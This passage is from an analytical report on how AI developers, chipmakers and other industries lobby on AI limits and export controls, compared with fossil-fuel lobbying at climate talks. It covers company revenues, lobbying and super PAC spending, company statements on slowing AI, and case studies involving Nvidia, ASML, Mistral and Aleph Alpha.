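The coalition used a different measure for the conference in Antalya in November 2026. Kick Big Polluters Out's *Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks* (2026) counts 103 companies and associations whose climate lobbying was scored poorly by the think tank InfluenceMap, and which sent about 500 delegates in total. This total is about two-thirds lower than the earlier one, but the two are not directly comparable because the new count leaves out fossil-fuel companies with better scores and includes banks, food producers and technology companies. The largest delegation belonged to the International Emissions Trading Association, which promotes carbon markets. Campaigners consider these markets a false solution, but lobbying for them is different from lobbying against any limit.

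The lists are incomplete too. Transparency International's *Fuelling Delay* found that nearly one in six participants in Baku had not disclosed an affiliation.

The way fossil-fuel representatives got into the talks is more informative than their number, because a government that puts an oil executive on its delegation has chosen to give that person access and may already agree with them. Of the delegates counted in Antalya, 31 were on official negotiating delegations and 222 had "overflow" badges, which governments give to guests outside their official teams. *Fossil fuel lobbyists flood COP30 climate talks in Brazil* (2025) reports that the official delegations of Japan, France and Norway in Belém included 33, 22 and 17 fossil-fuel representatives. *Polluting Industries Swarm COP31, Outnumber Climate-Vulnerable Nations* (Anderson, 2026) cites a separate count in which Italy's delegation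 to Antalya contained 50, up from 12 a year earlier. EU governments as a group, however, brought fewer, according to *EU brings fewer fossil fuel lobbyists to COP31 following public pressure* (Sabido, 2026).

None of these figures measures whether lobbyists changed a delegation's position. To measure that, researchers would need to know what the delegation planned to say, whom its members met and what they said afterwards, and compare it with similar delegations that had no such contact. Attendance, like lobbying expenditure, may also rise because companies fear that governments will act. The Global Climate Coalition sent 25 people to Berlin in 1995 but did not get the outcome it wanted. Norway took executives of its state oil company to Belém, yet it had ratified the Kyoto Protocol when the United States and Australia refused.

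Countries settle most of their negotiating position before their delegates arrive. The United States sent no delegation to Belém or Antalya, so no lobbyist there could have influenced its negotiators, yet in those two years it moved further from international climate commitments than any other large emitter.

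## What AI developers and chipmakers stand to lose, and what they lobby for

An AI limit would affect fewer companies than the Kyoto Protocol did, and the largest of them depend almost entirely on the activity it would restrict. This makes the AI industry a concentrated producer interest of the kind Olson described. But AI developers, chipmakers and data-center owners would lose different things, and some developers ask for rules that others spend money to prevent. Most of their lobbying has so far concerned domestic law, because governments are not yet negotiating an AI limit.

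### The money at stake

Nvidia has the most revenue to lose. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that data center sales made up about 93 percent of Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter. DuPont had far less of its business at stake when it accepted limits on CFCs.

| Company | Revenue in latest quarter | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $115.8 billion | $65.3 billion net income |
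| Anthropic | $17 billion | $0.6 billion operating loss |
| OpenAI | About $10 billion | $10.9 billion adjusted operating loss |

The Anthropic figures come from a securities filing that Fortune described in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), and the OpenAI figures come from The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). The three companies' profit measures are not directly comparable.

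Anthropic also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, so the company can pay only if it keeps growing quickly.

Investors are counting on the same growth. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking money at about $1.4 trillion. These valuations are roughly 30 and 35 times the companies' respective annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors who buy at these prices are paying largely for models that do not exist yet.

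### How a training halt would hit each kind of company

An AI developer would stay in business under an agreement that halted only training. It could keep selling its existing models and would save what it spends on new ones. The leading developer might benefit for a while, because no rival could overtake it.

A cap on computing power would hurt the leading developer more than a complete halt, because competitors could train models up to the cap. Customers would then have several models of similar quality to choose from, and prices would fall. Under either a cap or a halt, a developer with commitments like Anthropic's would have ordered far more computing capacity than it could pay for without better models to sell.

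Chipmakers are more exposed to a halt in training, because their equipment lasts for years and so their sales depend on how fast customers are expanding. Suppose AI companies own 100 chips, 40 for training and 60 for running models for customers. Each year they replace 20 old chips, add 20 for training and add 30 for customers, so they buy 70. After a halt, they could move 30 of the idle training chips to customers and buy only the 20 replacements. Chipmakers would lose more than 70 percent of their sales in the first year, even though customers' use of AI kept growing as before. Sales would partly recover once the idle chips ran out. The real drop would probably be smaller, because developers also need chips for research that a halt might permit.

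A data-center owner cannot easily sell its buildings and power contracts, but it can rent them to companies that run models rather than train them. An oil refinery has no comparable second use. The data-center owner's main risk is a tenant that cannot pay. Other companies expect income from Anthropic's spending commitments, so a halt that stopped Anthropic's growth would hurt them too.

Some companies are both developers and suppliers. Google trains models, designs its own AI chips and rents out data centers, so under limits on AI it could lose as a supplier but gain as a developer with a strong existing product.

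These are the effects of a halt, the harshest kind of AI limit. A treaty that allowed training after safety tests would mainly delay companies. Developers could reasonably accept some treaties and fight others, but Nvidia has reason to resist anything that slows data center construction.

### Lobbying in Washington

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the news division of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. The third-quarter total is only about five cents for every thousand dollars of their revenue.

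Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), nearly as much as the other three combined. But Meta also lobbies about its social networks. More broadly, Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026).

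Nvidia's lobbying spending has changed the most. It rose to $4.9 million in 2025, seven times the 2024 figure, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. That year the company campaigned against limits on chip sales to China, and the federal government later loosened those limits.

The companies lobbied mostly on domestic subjects. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists the subjects for the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI reported lobbying on copyright, cloud computing, infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy, while Meta's lobbyists worked on child safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy infrastructure. The companies might still lobby on a treaty. American manufacturers founded the Global Climate Coalition almost two years before negotiations on the climate convention opened, and an industry that already has lobbyists and friendly legislators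 could turn to a treaty much faster.

Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". He overstated this, since POGO's total includes Anthropic, which asks Congress for binding rules. Brulle's figures on climate lobbying also include groups that favor regulation.

Other industries, such as music, also lobby against AI companies. Bloomberg Government found that the Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, and that a songwriters' society paid more to registered lobbyists than Anthropic did. It also described the record companies' spending as rivaling Nvidia's, but it probably counted only fees to outside firms, since Nvidia's full total was $4.9 million. These music groups want payment for the use of their work and control over it. They might not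 care about a cap on the most capable models, so they are uncertain allies for an AI limit.

### Leading the Future and Public First

The companies and their investors have spent far more on elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports more than $180 million in donations to industry-affiliated political groups before the November 2026 midterm elections. The donors include OpenAI, Anthropic, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Much of the money went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

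The total combines money from donors who wanted opposite policies, but the Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on political money, treats it as one industry's attempt to drown out the public.

Leading the Future is the largest network. Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman are its main funders, and it began in 2025 with $100 million, according to Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. It wants a single national framework for AI that overrides state laws, and it works to defeat legislators who support tougher rules. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the industry's argument that 50 sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage.

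Meta has pledged tens of millions of dollars to its own super PACs, which back state candidates friendly to the technology industry.

Public First Action supports candidates who want more regulation. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026, although Stan notes that the company restricted the money to policy education. Anthropic said at the time that the group would support transparency rules for developers, controls on chip exports, and states' right to pass their own laws unless Congress enacted stronger protections.

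The two networks opposed each other in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in New York. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. According to an analysis of campaign records by the news site The Intercept, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries across the country, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores, who lost in June.

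Bores said afterwards that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". His defeat may still have frightened other legislators who were considering sponsoring AI bills, which would be a reason to spend so heavily on one seat. But the total includes money on both sides, and it is impossible to tell from one primary whether the money decided the result.

### The November results

White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the day after the election. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

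*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes $170 million of the $250 million in midterm spending to the cryptocurrency industry, which leaves about $80 million for AI. The cryptocurrency industry also suffered the most expensive defeat, in the Ohio Senate race.

The AI groups did poorly as well. Their biggest general-election bet lost in South Carolina, as did most of the Republicans they backed (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", but it competes with these groups.

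The results are weak evidence of how much AI money can influence elections, because little of it went to contested general-election races. The Intercept's analysis put that share at 5 percent of direct spending in late October. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still had $34 million in cash. It can use that money in the next primaries, where fewer people vote and a large advertising budget probably has more effect.

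Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centers with helping the Democrats win control of Congress. The Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area. People who live near a planned data center have a concentrated interest of their own, which helps explain why they organize. They object mainly to its effects on the environment and their quality of life, and would not automatically support a treaty on AI training. But a treaty that slowed construction would serve both these residents and people worried about losing control of AI.

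### What the companies say about slowing down

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu describes it as a one-page voluntary pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding". The accord leaves open the possibility of later laws but sets no limit on training. It resembles the voluntary climate plan of 1993, except that the companies themselves signed the accord.

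Beyond the accord, OpenAI has said the most about slowing down. In September Altman told staff that the company might join a voluntary safety pause if rival developers did too, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Later that month he told the United Nations Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down alone before and would do so again. He asked for common standards on testing and human oversight so that countries could verify one another's compliance, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). He also said companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control.

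On 30 November, Altman and Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, endorsing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people while calling it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They proposed that the limits evolve and that developers be required to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. In a short commentary, Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh, since a requirement to demonstrate safeguards could stop a training run. But a limit that changes with people's expectations may never constrain developers, and the outcome would depend on who sets the limit.

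Brockman has signed a statement in favor of limits on AI and is a leading funder of the network that campaigns against state AI laws. These positions are logically compatible, because a single national framework could contain strict limits. But the network also works to defeat legislators who write AI bills, which fits poorly with seeking such a framework.

Google's clearest statements came from Demis Hassabis, co-founder of its laboratory Google DeepMind. In 2025 he proposed international bodies modeled on the CERN physics laboratory and the International Atomic Energy Agency. In January 2026 he told Bloomberg that he would favor a pause if every other company and country also paused. That condition is the participation problem, and until governments solve it, Google gives up nothing by supporting a pause on these terms.

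Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said at the White House that the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. He was talking about checks on models, not slower development. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there that safety and innovation do not conflict. If he is right, developers do not need to slow down for the sake of safety. That view suits Nvidia's commercial interests because it sells the chips.

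Many AI company employees want more government action than their companies have asked for. In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. It did not call for an immediate halt. The coal miners' union, by contrast, sided with the mine owners against Kyoto. AI researchers can find other well-paid work more easily than coal miners could, so a limit threatens them less.

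### Anthropic's delayed training run

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the most detailed proposals of any developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he asks for a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in each company, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and government power over the pace of development. He also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. But he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

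Amodei announced in the same essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He explained that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for its model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model (quoted in full in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

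Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants an international slowdown, think the six-week delay will make little difference. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because Anthropic's research continues during it. The group expects more from another proposal in the essay, a waiting period before a company may use a new model to improve later ones. It estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. These estimates come from the group's own model and are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the two-to-three-day figure is slightly too low.

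The delay is therefore stronger evidence of Anthropic's willingness to accept a loss than of how to slow AI. The company gave up some of its lead but no current sales, and a treaty could require it to give up much more.

Other critics suspect Amodei of self-interest. Huang said in 2025 that Amodei seemed to think AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, says many people suspect that Amodei's warnings protect his market position, but rejects this as a misreading of someone with a real sense of obligation.

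Anthropic's proposals give some support to both readings. A large developer can afford audits more easily than a new one, and chip controls hold back Chinese competitors but also lose Nvidia customers. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei opposes any weakening of companies' legal liability and any broad ban on state AI laws. A company that wanted only protection from competitors would probably have asked for both. Mowshowitz, who supports stricter limits, considers Anthropic's record mixed because it sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not.

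In treaty negotiations, a company's motives may matter less than the terms it will accept. DuPont had commercial reasons for supporting a limit on CFCs, but its support was no less useful to negotiators. The harder problem is that Anthropic wants the chip controls that Nvidia lobbies against, so a government that follows one company's advice will face opposition from the other.

### Cost studies of AI rules and export controls

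AI and chip industry groups have also paid for or promoted cost studies, some of which resemble the American Petroleum Institute's. The closest match is *How Restrictions to Trade with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors* (Varas and Varadarajan, 2020), which the Boston Consulting Group wrote for the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group. It estimated that American chip companies would lose 37 percent of their revenue and 18 percentage points of world market share under a complete ban on sales to Chinese customers, and 16 percent of their revenue under the restrictions then in force.

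The consultants reasoned that chip companies pay for research out of sales, so losing Chinese customers would leave them less to spend on it. Their products would then fall behind, and they would lose customers in other countries as well. The size of these further losses depends on how quickly foreign competitors could catch up, which is a matter of judgment. The consultants acknowledged concerns about national security but did not put a value on the security that restrictions might bring. CRA's later models likewise left out the benefits of lower emissions.

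American chip sales did not collapse after the government imposed much broader controls in 2022. Nvidia's revenue in one quarter of 2026 was more than ten times its revenue for its entire 2020 financial year. This is not a fair test of the forecast, because the controls fell short of a complete ban and few people in 2020 expected the AI boom. But it shows that new demand can easily outweigh the effect such a study tries to measure, much as cheap gas and a recession threw off the emissions forecasts for 2010.

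Independent economists have also found that export controls are costly. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), Crosignani and colleagues, some at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined American suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to the controls. The suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 percent relative to the market, a combined loss of about $130 billion. As with Kyoto, a public body estimated the policy's costs without industry funding, but did not estimate its benefits.

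A study of the European Union's AI Act has a clearer fault. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation estimated that the proposed law would cost 31 billion euros over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent. The center belongs to a Washington think tank that takes money from technology companies. Mueller started from a study for the European Commission that put the cost of compliance at up to 17 percent of spending on an AI system.

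Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the Commission's study, replied that Mueller had misused their number. It was an upper bound for companies that followed none of the required practices already, and it applied only to "high-risk" systems, which the Commission expected to be 5 to 15 percent of the total. Mueller had applied it to all AI spending, a more basic error than any in the 1998 comparison of Kyoto studies. If companies spend 100 million euros on AI and a tenth of that goes to high-risk systems, a 17 percent surcharge costs 17 million euros when applied to everything but 1.7 million when applied only to the high-risk systems.

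There is less evidence linking these studies to officials' decisions than there is linking CRA to Chuck Hagel's Senate speech. The super PACs' main argument, that state rules would help China, does not need a cost estimate. It appeals to national security, which opponents of Kyoto could rarely do, and officials may find it persuasive whatever the economic cost.

None of these studies estimates the cost of an AI limit, and such an estimate would be much harder to check than CRA's. CRA could draw on decades of data about how companies respond to energy prices. An economist who studied a training halt would have to guess how much income would have come from models that no one has built. A sponsor who wanted a large estimate could therefore get one by choosing an economist who was already optimistic about AI. If new models would have added one percentage point a year to economic growth, a five-year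 halt would leave the economy about 5 percent smaller, a bigger loss than CRA predicted from the stricter emissions cut. If they would have added a tenth of a point, the loss would be about half a percent.

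## Cases in which AI and chip companies sought to change a government's position

Lobbying reports show what companies spent and on which subjects, but not whether any official changed position. Judging that requires knowing what a government wanted before a company approached it, what the company asked for, whom it met, what the government did next and what else had changed in the meantime. At least some of this is known for five disputes over chips and AI rules. Nvidia's is the most useful, because the company wanted several things from the American government within six months and got only some of them.

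### Nvidia's requests in 2025

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, mainly because the Chinese military could use them. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for Chinese customers. In April 2025 the Trump administration also restricted one of these chips, the H20.

| Date | What Nvidia wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Permission to sell the H20 again | The government promised licenses |
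| August 2025 | To hand over less than the 20% of H20 revenue Trump asked for | 15% |
| October 2025 | Permission to sell chips of its newest generation, Blackwell | Trump did not raise it with China |
| December 2025 | No rule giving American buyers priority | Congress left the rule out of the defense bill |
| December 2025 | Permission to sell the H200, its second-best chip | Allowed, with a 25% fee |

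Nvidia expected the H20 restriction to cost it $5.5 billion. *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips* (Kurtenbach, 2025) reports that Huang and other technology executives lobbied Trump to lift the restriction, and that Huang met him shortly before Nvidia announced the reversal on 14 July. The executives argued that export controls would push other countries toward Chinese technology.

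The sequence of events is consistent with company influence, but Fortune (2025) described the reversal as part of a trade truce with China, which would mean that Trump gave up the restriction to get something from Beijing. Huang also played down his role, saying "I don't think I changed his mind" (*New York Times*, quoted in Windows Central), though he had good reason to do so, since few presidents like to hear that a chief executive persuaded them. Company influence and the trade truce could both explain the reversal, because Trump would have found the restriction easier to trade away if Huang had convinced him that the H20 was harmless.

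Huang's influence on the price is clearer. Trump said he first asked for 20 percent of Nvidia's Chinese revenue and Huang bargained him down to 15, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, AMD to pay US government 15% of revenue* (2025). Trump also floated the sale of a reduced Blackwell chip for a cut of 30 to 50 percent, according to OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%* (2025). A payment doesn't make a chip less useful to an army, so these offers suggest that Trump was weighing more than security.

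Nvidia's request to sell Blackwell chips to China is the best test of how much influence Huang's access to Trump gave him. The two spoke often, and the sales might have been worth tens of billions of dollars. Trump wanted to discuss the request with Xi Jinping when they met in South Korea on 30 October. Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan (2025), in *Trump officials torpedoed Nvidia’s push to export AI chips to China*, report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Trump the sales would threaten national security. The trade representative, Jamieson Greer, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also opposed them. Trump dropped the subject. Huang had the same access as in July but failed, apparently because Trump's advisers were nearly united against the sales.

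### The GAIN AI Act and the H200

The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under an arms embargo. Its supporters tried to attach it to the defense bill that Congress passes every year. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called it "even more detrimental to the United States" than Biden's earlier system of worldwide chip controls (TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*). He met Trump and members of Congress on 3 December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Lawmakers left the measure out of the defense bill that week.

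The White House had also been working against the bill for months. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, was urging Republican senators to drop it in September. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) explains that the administration thought the bill would undermine its strategy of selling American chips all over the world. In November, officials asked Congress to reject it (Bloomberg's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025)). TTNews' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* presents the result as a massive lobbying victory, and the meetings are on record, but we cannot tell from the result how much Nvidia contributed, because the White House was pressing for the same thing.

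Companies were also divided over the bill. Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, supported it because it would have given them priority over Chinese buyers. They lost, so the outcome was not simply a victory of industry over government.

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025) cites an estimate that the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, which the same administration had restricted eight months earlier. Officials saw the decision as a compromise. They feared a complete ban would help Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, but they still refused to allow sales of Blackwell chips.

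Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) attributes the decision more directly to Huawei's progress. It cites one person familiar with the discussions, who said Trump had concluded that the H200 carried a lower security risk because Huawei already offered AI systems of similar performance. This is consistent with reports that the H200 was better than any Chinese chip, since Huawei can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them.

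This explanation does not rule out the influence of lobbying. Huang had argued for years that export controls would only help Chinese chipmakers, and Sacks had been making a similar case inside the White House. The officials may have based their view on intelligence about Huawei, on Huang's arguments, or on both.

The decision brought Nvidia little business at first. According to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but none had shipped. Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. Beijing had been telling Chinese companies to avoid American chips, and lobbying in Washington could not change that.

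### Smuggling and the tracking bill

Congress considered three more bills in 2026. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, the Chip Security Act would require companies to track where their chips go, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment. A former congressional staff member called Nvidia the biggest opponent of the first two, according to *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. A trade group that includes Nvidia opposed all three.

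The argument over tracking shows how a company can use its knowledge of its own products in lobbying. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which also represents Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia staff had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) notes that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions. Foster wants the bill to pass, which is a reason for some caution about his recollection, but a tool Nvidia had announced in December 2025 supports it. The tool, Fleet Intelligence, could indicate which country a chip was in.

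Until the Justice Department brought indictments in 2025, Nvidia also argued that nobody was smuggling its chips. Officials who relied on the company for information about its supply chain would have underestimated the problem. Investigators are now asking whether Nvidia misled officials or failed to look for smuggling.

The administration did not always follow its formal policy. Lutnick had not carried out a crackdown on companies suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China, although Trump approved it three times in 2026 (AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026)). Such a delay could be the most valuable thing a lobby obtains, because it leaves no vote or announcement behind. But this delay could also have resulted from trade talks with Beijing or ordinary bureaucratic conflict. Lutnick had opposed Nvidia over Blackwell a year earlier, so he was not a reliable ally.

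### Huang before the Senate

The politics changed on 29 October 2026, when the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. Huang acknowledged an affair and resigned on 12 November. Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate him, and the board did so on 23 November.

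In the meantime the Commerce Department tightened the controls with a rule of 16 November, which requires licenses for exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and for data centers abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued it. That suggests other parts of the government had lost patience with Lutnick's department. The new country requirements exempt many transactions with companies headquartered in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). So the rule is easier on American cloud companies than on Nvidia's Asian customers.

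Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", he told the chairman, Tim Scott. He said Nvidia had complied with the law and had not knowingly sold to smugglers. Asked about companies that rent out Nvidia's chips, he said the final users were "not my customers" and that identifying them was a real problem. He still argued that American companies should be free to sell older chips to China where the government allows it. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports these exchanges, and also that a Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

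In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), Huang said that "America should always have access to the most advanced chips first", a principle the sponsors of the GAIN AI Act might have written themselves. Nvidia had objected to the 2025 bill as unnecessary, saying the company would never deprive American customers, so his statement is not quite a reversal. But it shows that Nvidia was willing to endorse the goal while fighting a law that would have enforced it.

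McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, complains that Huang gave no figure for how many chips had reached China. McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, favors tighter controls and expects Congress to pass three export measures by the end of 2026, including a ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell chips to China. If he is right, Nvidia will lose much of the freedom it defended in 2025, even though the president wanted its chief executive back.

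In November, the Trump administration also sought to influence a company, the reverse of the usual lobbying. Trump telephoned Huang twice while Huang was out of office, and Vance offered to have officials reassure the board about a return. The administration evidently considered Nvidia's leadership important to its own plans, and officials who think this way may favor a company without being asked.

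### ASML and the Dutch government

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. It also leads the market in the older deep ultraviolet machines, which Chinese chipmakers still buy in large numbers. Losing its sales to China would hurt ASML badly, and few other companies matter as much to the Dutch economy.

Dutch governments have nevertheless restricted ASML's sales several times. In 2018 the government licensed the export of an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. American officials objected and raised the matter with Prime Minister Mark Rutte when he visited the White House in 2019. The Dutch government let the license lapse. In 2023, after talks with the United States and Japan, it began to require export licenses for the newer deep ultraviolet machines, and in 2024 it extended the requirement to two older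 models.

Peter Wennink, ASML's chief executive until 2024, warned publicly that China would learn to build its own lithography machines if it could not buy ASML's. The Dutch government restricted the sales anyway. American pressure explains the timing of its decisions much better than anything ASML did.

ASML may still have influenced how far the restrictions went. The 2023 rule left out the older immersion machines that made up much of its Chinese business, and ASML said at the time that the rule would not materially affect its financial forecasts. Ministers who wanted to satisfy Washington while losing as little trade as possible would have left out the same machines without hearing from ASML. But they probably did hear from it, since officials could hardly write technical limits for these machines without consulting the company that makes them.

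The MATCH Act has brought the Dutch government and ASML closer together. The U.S. bill would cover deep ultraviolet immersion machines and the servicing of machines already in China, and it gives allies 150 days to adopt matching rules, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). Dutch ministers had gone to Washington twice about the bill by June 2026 (NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026)). Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) reports that in November the government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill went "far, far too far" and might end ASML's business in China. DutchReview's *Dutch cabinet goes all in to block US law that threatens ASML* describes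 the cabinet also opposing the bill in Brussels.

The Dutch government was therefore lobbying a foreign legislature for an outcome that would greatly benefit one company. But it also wanted to protect its sovereignty. Sjoerdsma said that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*), and most governments would resent a foreign law that sets their export policy. The 2023 and 2024 restrictions were at least formally Dutch decisions. If the cabinet accepted the same restrictions when Washington negotiated them instead of legislating, that would suggest sovereignty was its main objection. A refusal would suggest it was mainly protecting ASML's sales.

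### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the EU's AI Act

France and Germany changed position more clearly. In 2022, while chairing the Council of the European Union, where member governments negotiate laws, France proposed that the AI Act impose some duties on general-purpose AI. These are models with many different uses, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. In December 2022 the governments, including those of France and Germany, agreed on a text that would have applied some of the rules for high-risk systems to such models, with the details to be settled later. The European Parliament asked for broader duties in June 2023.

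By November 2023, France and Germany opposed any binding rules for the models themselves. With Italy, they circulated a paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, at first without penalties, and the negotiations almost broke down.

Two young companies had become important in the meantime. Mistral started in Paris in the spring of 2023, and Aleph Alpha, from Heidelberg, announced an investment of about $500 million from a group of German companies that November. Both wanted the law to regulate uses of AI, not the underlying models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argued for this publicly that month.

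Both start-ups' access to government is well documented. Cédric O, the French minister for digital affairs until May 2022, was an adviser to Mistral and one of its early shareholders. He and Mensch both sat on the committee that the French government appointed in September 2023 to advise it on generative AI. In June, they and more than 150 other executives had signed an open letter warning that Parliament's version would damage European competitiveness. Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, appeared at the announcement of the investment in Aleph Alpha. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argued that the two start-ups had served as a respectable front for American companies that wanted the same thing.

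The timing suggests that Mistral may have influenced France's position, since the company did not exist when France proposed rules for general-purpose AI in 2022. But OpenAI released ChatGPT only a week before governments settled their position that December, and over the following year every government revised its view of what such models were worth. President Macron wanted a French competitor to the American companies and would have worried about regulation that might hold one back. German ministers had their own reasons to want a domestic supplier.

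Italy signed the same paper as France and Germany, but its role is harder to attribute to Mistral or Aleph Alpha because it had no developer of similar prominence. It may have followed its two larger partners or shared their general dislike of regulation.

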